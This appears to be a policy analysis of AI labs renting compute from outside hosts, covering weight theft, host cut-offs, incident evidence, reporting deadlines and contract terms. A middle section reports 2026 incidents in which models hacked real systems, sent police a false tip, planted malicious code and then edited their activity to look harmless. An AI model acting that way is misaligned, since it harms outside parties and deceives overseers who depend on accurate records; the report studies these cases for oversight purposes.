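| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | About a day | Violent posts by users | About five weeks |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Not public, though the press had exposed the project seven weeks earlier | Mass surveillance of civilians | The unit reportedly moved its data before the cut-off |
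| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | None, according to Nayara | European sanctions | About eight days |
| Google and UniSuper, 2024 | None | A mistake by Google's staff | About a week for the first members to regain access |

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it would suspend the site's hosting just before midnight the next day. Amazon had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that it should have had 30 days to fix the problem, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the hosting.

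Parler's chief executive had said that the company avoided Amazon's proprietary technology and might need up to a week to rebuild elsewhere. Rebuilding took five weeks, mainly because other suppliers didn't want Parler as a customer. Many companies would want an AI lab as a customer, but they might have no chips to spare.

The Israeli unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls with Microsoft was less disrupted, because *The Guardian*'s report in August 2025 in effect gave it notice. The unit reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the report, before Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in late September. Microsoft continued to serve the rest of Israel's defence ministry.

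On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their email and other Microsoft services. Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut off services it had fully paid for, although neither Indian nor American law required this. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about eight days after cutting them off. A lab that has done nothing to offend its host can therefore still lose its machines because of a government's actions, even if those actions are unrelated to AI safety.

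In May 2024, Google's software deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google's staff had left one setting blank during setup, so an internal tool set the service to end after a year. UniSuper received no warning because the software processed the deletion as routine. The fund recovered partly because it had kept backups with another company. No contract term about notice would have helped, and a friendly host can make this kind of mistake as easily as a hostile one.

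A sudden cut-off would also leave the lab's weights in the host's building, readable on any server still running. Those servers should therefore shut down by themselves when they lose contact with the lab.

### Could a host's veto make AI safer?

People outside a lab may be glad that somebody else can switch off its models, though Anthropic's staff would understandably prefer that Musk couldn't switch off Claude. A lab earns money from its models and may be slow to admit that one is dangerous, and in September OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed. A host has a physical switch that no model can disable by hijacking an account. Microsoft has already used its power as a host to stop what it judged to be serious abuse by the Israeli unit.

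SpaceX would be a poor choice for this role. Its own AI business would benefit if Claude went offline, and Musk has never defined what harming humanity means. It also has a reason not to act even when it should, because a third of its revenue is at stake. And it may know very little about what Claude is doing, particularly if confidential computing hides the work. Microsoft had to rely on journalists and its own billing records to learn what its customer was doing, even though the two were not competitors.

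A host can create danger by cutting off a lab's access to its hardware. The lab loses its monitoring and safety tests along with the model, and customers lose a service they may rely on for time-critical work. A lab that urgently needs replacement machines may also put its weights on hardware it would normally reject as insecure.

The host's power to stop a model is most useful when someone else decides when to use it. Anthropic, or a government body with no stake in either company, would decide that Claude had to stop at Colossus, so nobody would need to trust Musk's opinion of Claude. SpaceX would carry out the order if Anthropic's own controls had failed. SpaceX could still refuse to serve a tenant it considered reckless, but it would have to give the tenant enough notice to shut down properly and remove its weights.

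### Spreading the work over several hosts

A lab can't prevent a host from switching off its machines, so it has to be able to survive a shutdown. The obvious way to do this is to use several hosts. If Anthropic divided its work equally among four companies and lost one, the other three would each have to do a third more. If SpaceX had half the work and Anthropic lost it, the others would have to double theirs.

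SpaceX probably supplies less than half of the chips, though it may account for about half of the cost. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than long-term capacity, so the same money buys fewer chips.

If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, the company could also move customers onto machines that normally do research. According to Kahn, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. Most customers might notice only slower replies or tighter limits. But much of Anthropic's research would have to pause, and the company would have to deliberately protect its safety work, since paying customers would be competing for the same chips.

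Using more hosts makes a cut-off less harmful but a theft more likely. A company that hosts a quarter of Anthropic's work can interrupt only that quarter, but it still holds complete copies of the weights. With four such hosts, technicians and managers at four companies might be able to steal them. Anthropic could reduce this risk by running its most dangerous models at only two hosts and using the other two for models whose theft would matter less.

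Moving between hosts requires portable software. Anthropic already runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which is a considerable advantage over a lab tied to one design. A lab can copy the weights over a fast connection in minutes. Training is harder to move, because engineers tune a large run to one cluster's chips and network. A lab can at least avoid losing the run by regularly saving an encrypted copy with another company, as UniSuper did with its backups, though the lab then has another copy to guard.

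Anthropic told investors it plans to use Anthropic Direct, its leased sites, to replace the short-term computing power it buys when demand is high. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Anthropic would replace the SpaceX agreements first, because they are expensive and easy to end.

SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, but much of the capacity that could replace its machines will arrive later, if at all. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits. For example, Anthropic would no longer owe $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its building. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027.

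Anthropic also has firmer long-term commitments from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that payments under these will total about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month on average. SpaceX's $3.1 billion a month would still be about 45 percent of the combined bill. Anthropic will therefore probably depend on SpaceX for most of 2027, and SpaceX can leave at 90 days' notice throughout that time.

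Leased sites won't remove the problem entirely, because the partners who manage them will still control the doors and the power, and may run into trouble with their lenders or a government. But a property company with no AI models has nothing to gain from Claude going offline. If Anthropic owns or controls the network equipment, the cameras and the administrator accounts in those buildings, it will also be able to halt its own models there without help, though it will still need the partner to cut the power.

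## Getting to the evidence after an incident

After stopping a model or shutting out a suspected thief, a lab has to find out what happened. On rented hardware the host holds much of the evidence, and some of it disappears within minutes.

### What an investigator needs

The table starts with the evidence that disappears fastest. The times are typical ones and vary between companies.

| Evidence | When it disappears | Who can supply it |
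|---|---|---|
| Memory of a running server | Within seconds or minutes of a power cut | The lab, and the host if the hardware doesn't hide it |
| Network traffic records | After days or weeks | Whoever runs the router |
| Logins to management controllers and hypervisors | After days or months, depending on the settings | Only the host |
| Camera footage | Often after about a month, when the system records over it | Only the host, unless the lab owns the cameras |
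| Disks and failed drives | When a technician wipes or shreds them | The lab can copy files remotely, but only the host can hand over a drive |
| The server itself, with any device attached to it | At the next repair | Only the host |
| Door entries and repair orders | After months or years | Only the host |
| The lab's use logs and record of key releases | When the lab deletes them | The lab |
| The host's technicians, guards and administrators | When they forget or change jobs | Only the host, unless the police or a court steps in |
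| Permission to share the host's confidential information with regulators | It doesn't | Only the host |

In its first message, the lab should ask the host to preserve evidence and leave requests for an explanation until later. The host would switch off automatic deletion, stop repairs on the affected racks and disconnect the suspect servers from the network without turning them off. An honest host can do this within hours, before it knows who was at fault, whereas its lawyers may need weeks to approve an explanation.

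Investigators can examine a server's memory only while the server is on, but servers may be set to shut themselves down when they lose contact with the lab, as a precaution against theft. Before shutting down, each server could save an encrypted summary to its disk, listing the programs it was running, its open connections and the latest administrator commands.

A full copy of the memory would contain more, but it would be hard to handle as evidence. Copying the memory of eight B200 GPUs takes roughly 20 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The copy would include the model's weights and customers' conversations, so the lab would have to guard it as carefully as the server. The lab could hardly give the copy to the host, and it should think carefully before giving it to the police.

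If the lab suspects that somebody attached a device to a server's memory, an investigator has to open the server. If the host's repair crew replaces the motherboard first, the evidence may already be on its way back to the manufacturer.

Host staff may know things that no log contains, such as who asked for an unusual night shift. A lab can ask to interview them but can't make them talk, and they may reasonably fear for their jobs. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only AI developers' employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so they probably wouldn't cover a host's technician who repairs servers in Memphis.

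### When encryption hinders the investigation

Confidential computing hides a server's memory from honest hosts as well as dishonest ones. Suppose SpaceX's security staff noticed that one of their administrators had logged in to a Claude server at three in the morning. If the server were unprotected, they could search its memory for copying tools, but with confidential computing they would have to ask Anthropic what had happened inside.

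After an incident, Anthropic might not know what happened, because the hardware disables the debugging tools an investigator would normally use. A lab therefore has to build evidence collection into its own program before anything goes wrong. This feature could leak data, so the lab should encrypt the evidence the same way it encrypts its logs.

The lab can also lock itself out of the evidence. After a suspected theft, its staff may want to destroy the key to the stored weights, but then the investigator couldn't read the encrypted disks either. The staff should instead remove the key from the servers and keep one copy offline until the investigation ends.

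Encryption also limits what network records can prove. They show how much data left, when, and where it went. If a thief encrypted a terabyte before sending it, an investigator couldn't tell from the traffic whether it was a model or a large backup.

A lab can solve much of the evidence problem by preparing before an incident, so the problem doesn't justify leaving the weights unprotected.

### Reporting deadlines

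California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add another when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Does copying the weights count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
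| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably only in the same cases as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, and a reasonable suspicion is enough |

The Code's other deadlines depend on the type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

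Under California's definition, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the theft of Claude's weights from Colossus if nobody was hurt. New York's definitions have largely followed California's since the state amended its law in 2026, so the RAISE Act probably wouldn't require a report either. If the thief used the model to injure people a year later, both states would expect a report, but by then the host would probably have recorded over its camera footage.

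Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a lab sees a terabyte of unexplained data leave a rented data centre, and finds that its key service released a key even though no server had restarted. The lab asks the host for records the same day, but the host takes ten days to answer. Because the host keeps records of administrator logins for only seven days, those from 1 March have been deleted by then.

| Date | What happens |
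|---|---|
| 1 March | The lab notices the traffic and asks the host for help |
| 4 March | New York's deadline, if the lab already had good reason to believe that a reportable incident had happened |
| 6 March | The EU deadline |
| 8 March | The host's system overwrites the logins from 1 March |
| 11 March | The host answers |
| 14 March | New York's deadline, if the lab could conclude only from the host's answer that an incident had happened |
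| 16 March | California's deadline, if the lab discovered the incident on 1 March |
| 26 March | California's deadline, if the discovery came with the host's answer |
| 3 April | The latest date for the first EU update, if the lab sent its first report on 6 March |

The New York and California dates matter only if the theft has led to injury or death. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, her office said the 72 hours run from when the lab determines that an incident has occurred. A cautious lab would start counting once it had good reason to believe there had been one, since a regulator may not accept the host's failure to respond as a reason for starting later.

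The lab can meet all these deadlines without the host. On 6 March it would tell the EU's AI Office what its own router and key service had recorded, say that it suspected a theft, and promise more information. The host's slow answer matters because on 8 March its system overwrites the records that might have identified the thief. The delay would have mattered much less if the host had sent the lab a record of each login as it happened, or had suspended deletion on 1 March.

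A confidentiality clause could also limit what the lab reports. Such clauses usually let a company disclose what the law requires. But if nobody has been hurt, a report to California is probably voluntary, so the lab might need the host's permission to include the host's records.

### How investigators found the 2026 incidents

In 2026, several AI models acted outside their instructions on real computer systems. Investigators relied mainly on transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model reasoned, wrote and did.

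| Incident | When it happened | When investigators found it | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Staff gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's review of its models' actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 tries to plant malicious code | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about network traffic |

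The last of these happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and had deliberately allowed them internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

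AISI's staff then reviewed all 122 runs by scanning the transcripts with software and having experts read them. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The public page alone might have misled an investigator, but AISI had the transcript. GitHub helped remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The general security alarm had taken up to three days to go off, and AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

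Anthropic's own search took longer. In July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The search missed one set of transcripts, which included the break-in from January. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation.

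Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Even though Anthropic held all the records, it had taken seven months to find the first break-in.

Transcripts can also mislead an investigator about why a model did something. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when they strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

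To rerun a model in experiments after an incident, investigators need the exact version that caused it. Promptly deleting old versions leaves thieves less to steal, but it also makes these experiments impossible. A lab should therefore keep the weights of any model under investigation, preferably on its best-protected machines.

METR's access to Anthropic is a useful model for outside investigations. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. But Anthropic can release only its own employees from confidentiality, so SpaceX would have to agree if METR wanted to interview a technician at Colossus.

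### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a less severe group of cases. For example, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

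Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On the night of 18 July, it wrote in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

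Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). However, they had the evidence all along. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that once Anthropic told them, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

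The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because Anthropic already knew about the tip. But the reporting rules in California, New York and the EU concern reports to regulators, and set no deadline for telling the people affected.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the first delay for some kinds of incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because that task was supposed to involve real websites.

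Neither AISI nor Anthropic has publicly described using records from a company that owned the machines. AISI says its tests ran in its own research environment but doesn't say who owned the hardware. GitHub and the Philadelphia police had relevant records because they operated websites that the models had used. The investigators may have had little need for the hardware owner's records, since the models acted through software that AISI or Anthropic was already recording. But an administrator who bypassed that software to copy the weights would leave nothing in the transcripts, so an investigator would have to start with the hardware owner's records.

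### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US military is the clearest example of an organisation that used a lab's model but refused its conditions. Anthropic would not let the Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had told every federal agency to drop Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

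Anthropic challenged this in two courts, with different results. In August a federal district court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under another law, by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

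*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is an awkward precedent for safety commitments, because a lab needs some influence over a model after delivery to stop it if it is dangerous or to correct its behaviour. A customer can now cite a court that treated such influence as a danger.

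The dispute also left Anthropic's chief executive without an answer about a US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the war on Iran that began on 28 February. The US military chose targets in the war with the help of Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

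According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His statement doesn't show whether Claude contributed to the deaths, but it does suggest that Anthropic had no dependable way to find out. If Maven used Claude Gov, the national security version that Anthropic did not monitor, the company had no usage log of its own to check.

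The comparison with a commercial host holds for control of the evidence, because whoever runs the system keeps its records and decides what the lab may see, even after a fatal incident.

The two cases differ considerably in other ways. The government was Anthropic's customer, so it chose what to ask Claude and what to do with the answers. SpaceX does neither at Colossus, and Anthropic's own software can record the requests there. The government can also classify its records, whereas a court could order SpaceX to produce most of what it holds. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep serving its other customers, although the refusal was costly. If it refused SpaceX's terms, it could lose the machines that many of those customers depend on.

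## What a contract can secure

Anthropic depends on SpaceX's written promises where neither hardware nor its own staff can protect Claude at Colossus. A contract can oblige the host to admit inspectors, report a break-in and compensate Anthropic for a theft, but it can't stop an administrator from copying a file.

### Why SpaceX's agreements are not public

US securities rules let a company keep contracts it makes in the ordinary course of business unpublished, with four exceptions. One exception covers contracts on which the company's business substantially depends. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers argued that this exception didn't apply to the Anthropic agreements, because SpaceX could easily redeploy the computing capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

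Cape Fear Advisors objected in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX presented the agreements to investors as central to its business but treated them as too ordinary to file. At the price SpaceX disclosed before its share sale, the agreements were worth about $15 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. The argument about notice has also weakened because the companies later agreed that neither could give notice before January 2027.

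The agreements' terms on staff access, inspections, breaches and liability therefore remain unknown, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed them. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) groups the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's own filing. They include two office leases and a lease of chips, but no computing agreement with SpaceX.

### Three published contracts

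Other hosts' contracts give some idea of what a lab can obtain. AWS (2026) publishes a standard agreement for anyone who opens an account, last updated in June. Anthropic has surely negotiated different terms, since it has promised Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, has filed two negotiated contracts with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is the closest public equivalent of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX. It covers "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which OpenAI runs its own software. The *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a wider range of services and generally protects the customer less.

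| Subject | AWS, standard terms | CoreWeave with OpenAI | CoreWeave with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The clause binds only the customer, though AWS promises separately not to disclose customers' content | Binds both companies | Binds both companies |
| Staff access to the customer's data | Only to provide or maintain the service, or to obey the law | Only to obey the law | To provide the service, or to obey the law |
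| Checks by the customer | None | OpenAI may test the systems for weaknesses and ask about security standards | Meta may ask about security practices |
| Notice of a breach | None in the main agreement | Without undue delay, within a blacked-out limit | Immediately, within a blacked-out limit |
| Government demands | Notice, unless the law forbids it | Notice and help in seeking a court's protection | Notice where the law allows |
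| Limit on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months | Blacked out, with exceptions | Blacked out, with fewer exceptions |

Google's and Microsoft's standard terms in 2025 also generally limited damages to about a year's fees. Microsoft exempted breaches of confidentiality from the limit, but not those involving customers' data. An ordinary customer of any of the three large clouds would therefore struggle to recover the value of a stolen model.

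### Staff access and inspections

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI says CoreWeave may not "access, intercept, use, share or disclose" what OpenAI stores on the servers unless the law requires it. This covers any files that OpenAI uploads or creates there, so it should include model weights. CoreWeave can promise this because it doesn't need to see inside the servers to keep them running. SpaceX probably doesn't either, so Anthropic could reasonably ask it for the same wording.

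Confidentiality clauses mainly keep information from third parties, but SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which signed the agreements with Anthropic, also develops a competing model, Grok. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may share confidential information with staff who need it to carry out the contract, and may give work to its own affiliates without OpenAI's approval. If Anthropic's agreements have the same terms, SpaceX could assign Grok engineers to maintain the servers that run Claude. Those engineers still couldn't lawfully use what they saw, but Anthropic would have to prove that they had. A better clause would bar anyone who works on Grok from administering or repairing those servers.

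The main text of the contract gives OpenAI no general right to inspect CoreWeave's buildings or records. OpenAI may probe and attack the systems for weaknesses, but it must give CoreWeave the results and generally keep them confidential. Such tests can reveal that an outsider could break in, but they are unlikely to reveal a technician smuggling out a drive.

The contract lets OpenAI request stricter security as a new feature, which CoreWeave must provide at cost plus a profit margin unless that would be impracticable. The two companies still have to agree on the order. The clause is useful to a lab already using the host's hardware, because the lab can negotiate the price of sealed racks instead of arguing over whether the host should allow them.

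### Reporting a breach

If CoreWeave learns of a security incident, it must tell OpenAI, preserve the related records and cooperate with the investigation. This duty would have kept the login records from being overwritten in the example of the slow host, if CoreWeave had known about the incident.

The definition of an incident covers confidential information that an "unauthorized party" has reached. If a manager at the host ordered an administrator to copy the weights, the host could argue that the administrator was authorised. OpenAI would have a good answer, since a manager can't authorise access that the host has promised in the contract to prevent. But labs and hosts shouldn't leave this to a court, given how much trouble the undefined word "insider" caused in Anthropic's policy. The contract could define an incident as any access to the weights that the lab hasn't approved in writing.

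CoreWeave's contract with Meta covers unauthorised "use" as well as unauthorised access. This helps when a host's staff are allowed to handle a file for one purpose but use it for another.

### Government demands and new owners

All three contracts allow the host to obey a lawful government order, and none can require it to reveal an order that the law makes secret. A lab protects itself better by keeping the decryption key. A government that takes encrypted disks from the host then has to go to the lab for the key, although it might still get the weights from a running server.

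A neutral host can become a competitor if, for example, a rival lab buys it. AWS may transfer its standard agreement to a buyer without the customer's consent, and is then free of its obligations. CoreWeave and OpenAI may each transfer their whole contract in a merger. CoreWeave blacked out the next sentence in the contract, but the one after it mentions OpenAI's consent to a change of control, so OpenAI probably has some say.

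This may soon matter for smaller hosts, many of which borrow heavily to buy chips. In an October post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 such companies. Musk competes with them, so he isn't a neutral forecaster. Still, a lab's contract should cover what happens if a lender or liquidator takes over a building that holds its weights. The lab should at least have time to remove them before anyone new gets access to the building.

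### What the companies blacked out

Securities rules allow a company to withhold parts of a filed contract that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors, but a safety auditor may need those parts.

In the filed copy of its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave withheld the deadline for reporting a breach, both limits on damages, the approved subcontractors and the time each side has to correct a breach. The copy gives only the title of the Security Standards, the exhibit with the detailed rules. CoreWeave had to get OpenAI's consent before filing the terms, so OpenAI had a say in what was withheld.

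If SpaceX filed its agreements, it could black out the same information. An auditor should therefore ask Anthropic for the full text and all exhibits, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

### Deleting the weights when a lease ends

When a lease ends, copies of the weights may remain on working disks, in backups and on failed drives awaiting repair. The contracts differ in how fully they cover these copies.

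After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps a customer's content for at least 30 days so the customer can retrieve it, but the standard agreement sets no deadline for deleting it. Google's and Microsoft's terms in 2025 allowed up to about 180 days for deletion. On request, CoreWeave must delete Meta's data, including existing copies, after a recovery period whose length CoreWeave redacted. CoreWeave promises OpenAI "zero retention" under the unpublished Security Standards. If CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI breached it, it must also remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before selling the servers or giving them to another customer.

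A host can easily sign a certificate saying it has deleted a lab's model weights, but the lab has almost no way to check. The lab's best protection is to store only encrypted weights and destroy the key when it leaves the host. This immediately makes every encrypted copy useless, including those in backups the lab doesn't know about. It doesn't help if somebody made a readable copy or kept the key.

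The lab should also account for every drive by recording serial numbers at the start of the lease and whenever a drive is replaced. Suppose the lease began with 10,000 drives. If technicians remove 9,600 of them from the servers at the end, and the repair records list another 398 as shredded, two are missing and the host has to explain where they went. Lab staff should watch the shredding, because otherwise the host's records are the only evidence that those drives were destroyed.

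If the lab suspects a theft, the contract should let it postpone the scheduled wiping of particular machines while investigators examine them. It shouldn't let the host use that delay as a reason to keep everything else.

### Proving a breach and recovering the loss

A host faces no consequences for breaking a promise until the lab discovers it. Google took about 19 months to recognise the evidence that Ding had copied its chip secrets, even though that evidence was in its own records. A lab suing its host would need the host's records. A court can order the host to produce them, but that won't help if the host has already deleted them. The contract can shift some of the burden of proof to the host by requiring it to keep specified logs and treating missing logs as evidence against it.

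Limits on damages may let the lab recover only a small part of its loss. AWS's standard formula limits damages to the fees from the 12 months before the liability arose, so a tenant paying $3.1 billion a month could recover at most $37.2 billion after a full year. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* gives Anthropic's last reported valuation as $965 billion. A theft that reduced that valuation by 5 percent would cost shareholders about $48 billion. If the host stole the weights in the first week of the lease, the limit would be close to zero.

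AWS also excludes lost profits and "the value of your content" from what a customer can claim, which could rule out most of the loss even when it is below the limit. Under the agreement, such limits don't apply where the law doesn't allow them. For customers in the European Union who contract with AWS's European company, the limits don't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

If a CoreWeave manager ordered staff to copy a customer's unreleased model, the two CoreWeave contracts would probably treat the theft quite differently. OpenAI could claim unlimited damages, including lost revenue, because its contract lifts its limits on damages for wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality.

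Meta also has an exception for confidentiality, but under its contract with CoreWeave, a breach of the data or security sections doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality, so CoreWeave could argue that the blacked-out limit applied. A sentence that CoreWeave withheld from the same clause might help Meta, and both contracts are under New York law, where courts generally won't let a company use such a limit to avoid paying for deliberate harm. Meta might still win, but OpenAI would start from a much better position.

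Even OpenAI would face a limit on what it could recover if CoreWeave had merely been careless. A separate, redacted limit applies when an outside hacker gets in because CoreWeave neglected its security standards. OpenAI could argue that the failure was a breach of confidentiality, but CoreWeave would dispute that.

A lab may also have to keep paying the host it is suing. OpenAI can't deduct what CoreWeave owes it from the rent, and AWS's standard terms have a similar rule. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end its main agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. It is hard to know what would remedy a theft of weights, and the host might claim that deleting its copy is enough. A contract should list weight theft as a breach that can't be remedied, so that the lab can leave at once.

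A court probably can't act fast enough to stop a host from copying a model. A judge may issue an emergency order within a day or so, but a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. An order is more useful after the theft, when it could forbid the host to run the stolen model or to sell a new one trained with its help. It would do little about a copy in a country whose courts ignored it.

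### What the law provides without a contract

A lab has some legal rights even if its contract doesn't mention them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a stolen trade secret can sue for its own losses and the thief's gains, without counting the same money twice. A court can also forbid the thief to use the secret. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, with up to 10 years in prison for individuals. Companies can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to them, whichever is greater.

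Trade secret laws protect only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. If a lab left readable weights on a competitor's machines, with no contract clause about access, the competitor could argue that the lab had not taken such measures. Encryption and a strict contract help the lab counter that argument, as well as helping to keep the weights secret.

The laws also don't prohibit independent development. AWS's standard agreement expressly allows both sides to develop competing products, which is reasonable because Amazon makes software too. If a host's next model improved suddenly, the lab would have to prove that the host had used the lab's weights. The lab could easily recognise an exact copy if it could examine it, but it would be much harder to recognise a different model that the host had trained on the stolen model's answers.

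The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits this kind of theft less well. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, but a host owns the computer and authorises its administrators. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't broken this law by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. An administrator who may open every file on a server could raise a similar defence.

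The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put files off limits or whether a technical barrier, such as a password, is required. A lab that encrypts its weights and keeps the key is therefore in a stronger position than one that relies on a contract clause.

The trade secrets law also protects anyone who confidentially reveals a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Unlike California's protections for AI developers' staff, it covers people who work for a host, such as a technician who sees a theft. However, it only shields them from liability for revealing the secret, so their employer may still fire them for reporting it.

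### When theft does not pay

Suppose a host's managers think only about money. They compare the expected gain from stealing the weights with the expected cost. Theft doesn't pay if

p(D + R) > sG

where p is the chance that somebody catches the host and proves the theft, D is the damages and fines, R is the lost rent and reputation, s is the chance that the copying works, and G is the gain if it does. To find out how large the penalty must be, divide the expected gain by the chance of getting caught: D + R must exceed sG/p.

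Suppose, as a hypothetical, that successful copying would gain $20 billion. If copying has a 90 percent chance of working, the expected gain is $18 billion. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $180 billion to outweigh the expected gain. If encryption cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, the expected gain falls to $2 billion and a penalty of just over $20 billion is enough. The table adds two cases in which better logs and inspections raise the chance of getting caught to 50 percent.

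| Chance that copying works (s) | Chance of getting caught (p) | Penalty needed (D + R) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | More than $180 billion |
| 90% | 50% | More than $36 billion |
| 10% | 10% | More than $20 billion |
| 10% | 50% | More than $4 billion |

The first penalty, $180 billion, is about three years of SpaceX's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the law might not provide for one that large even in theory. If a court put the damages at $20 billion and added the maximum for wilful theft, the host would owe $60 billion. The largest criminal fine, three times the value of the secret, would add another $60 billion. The remaining $60 billion would have to come from the host's lost rent and reputation.

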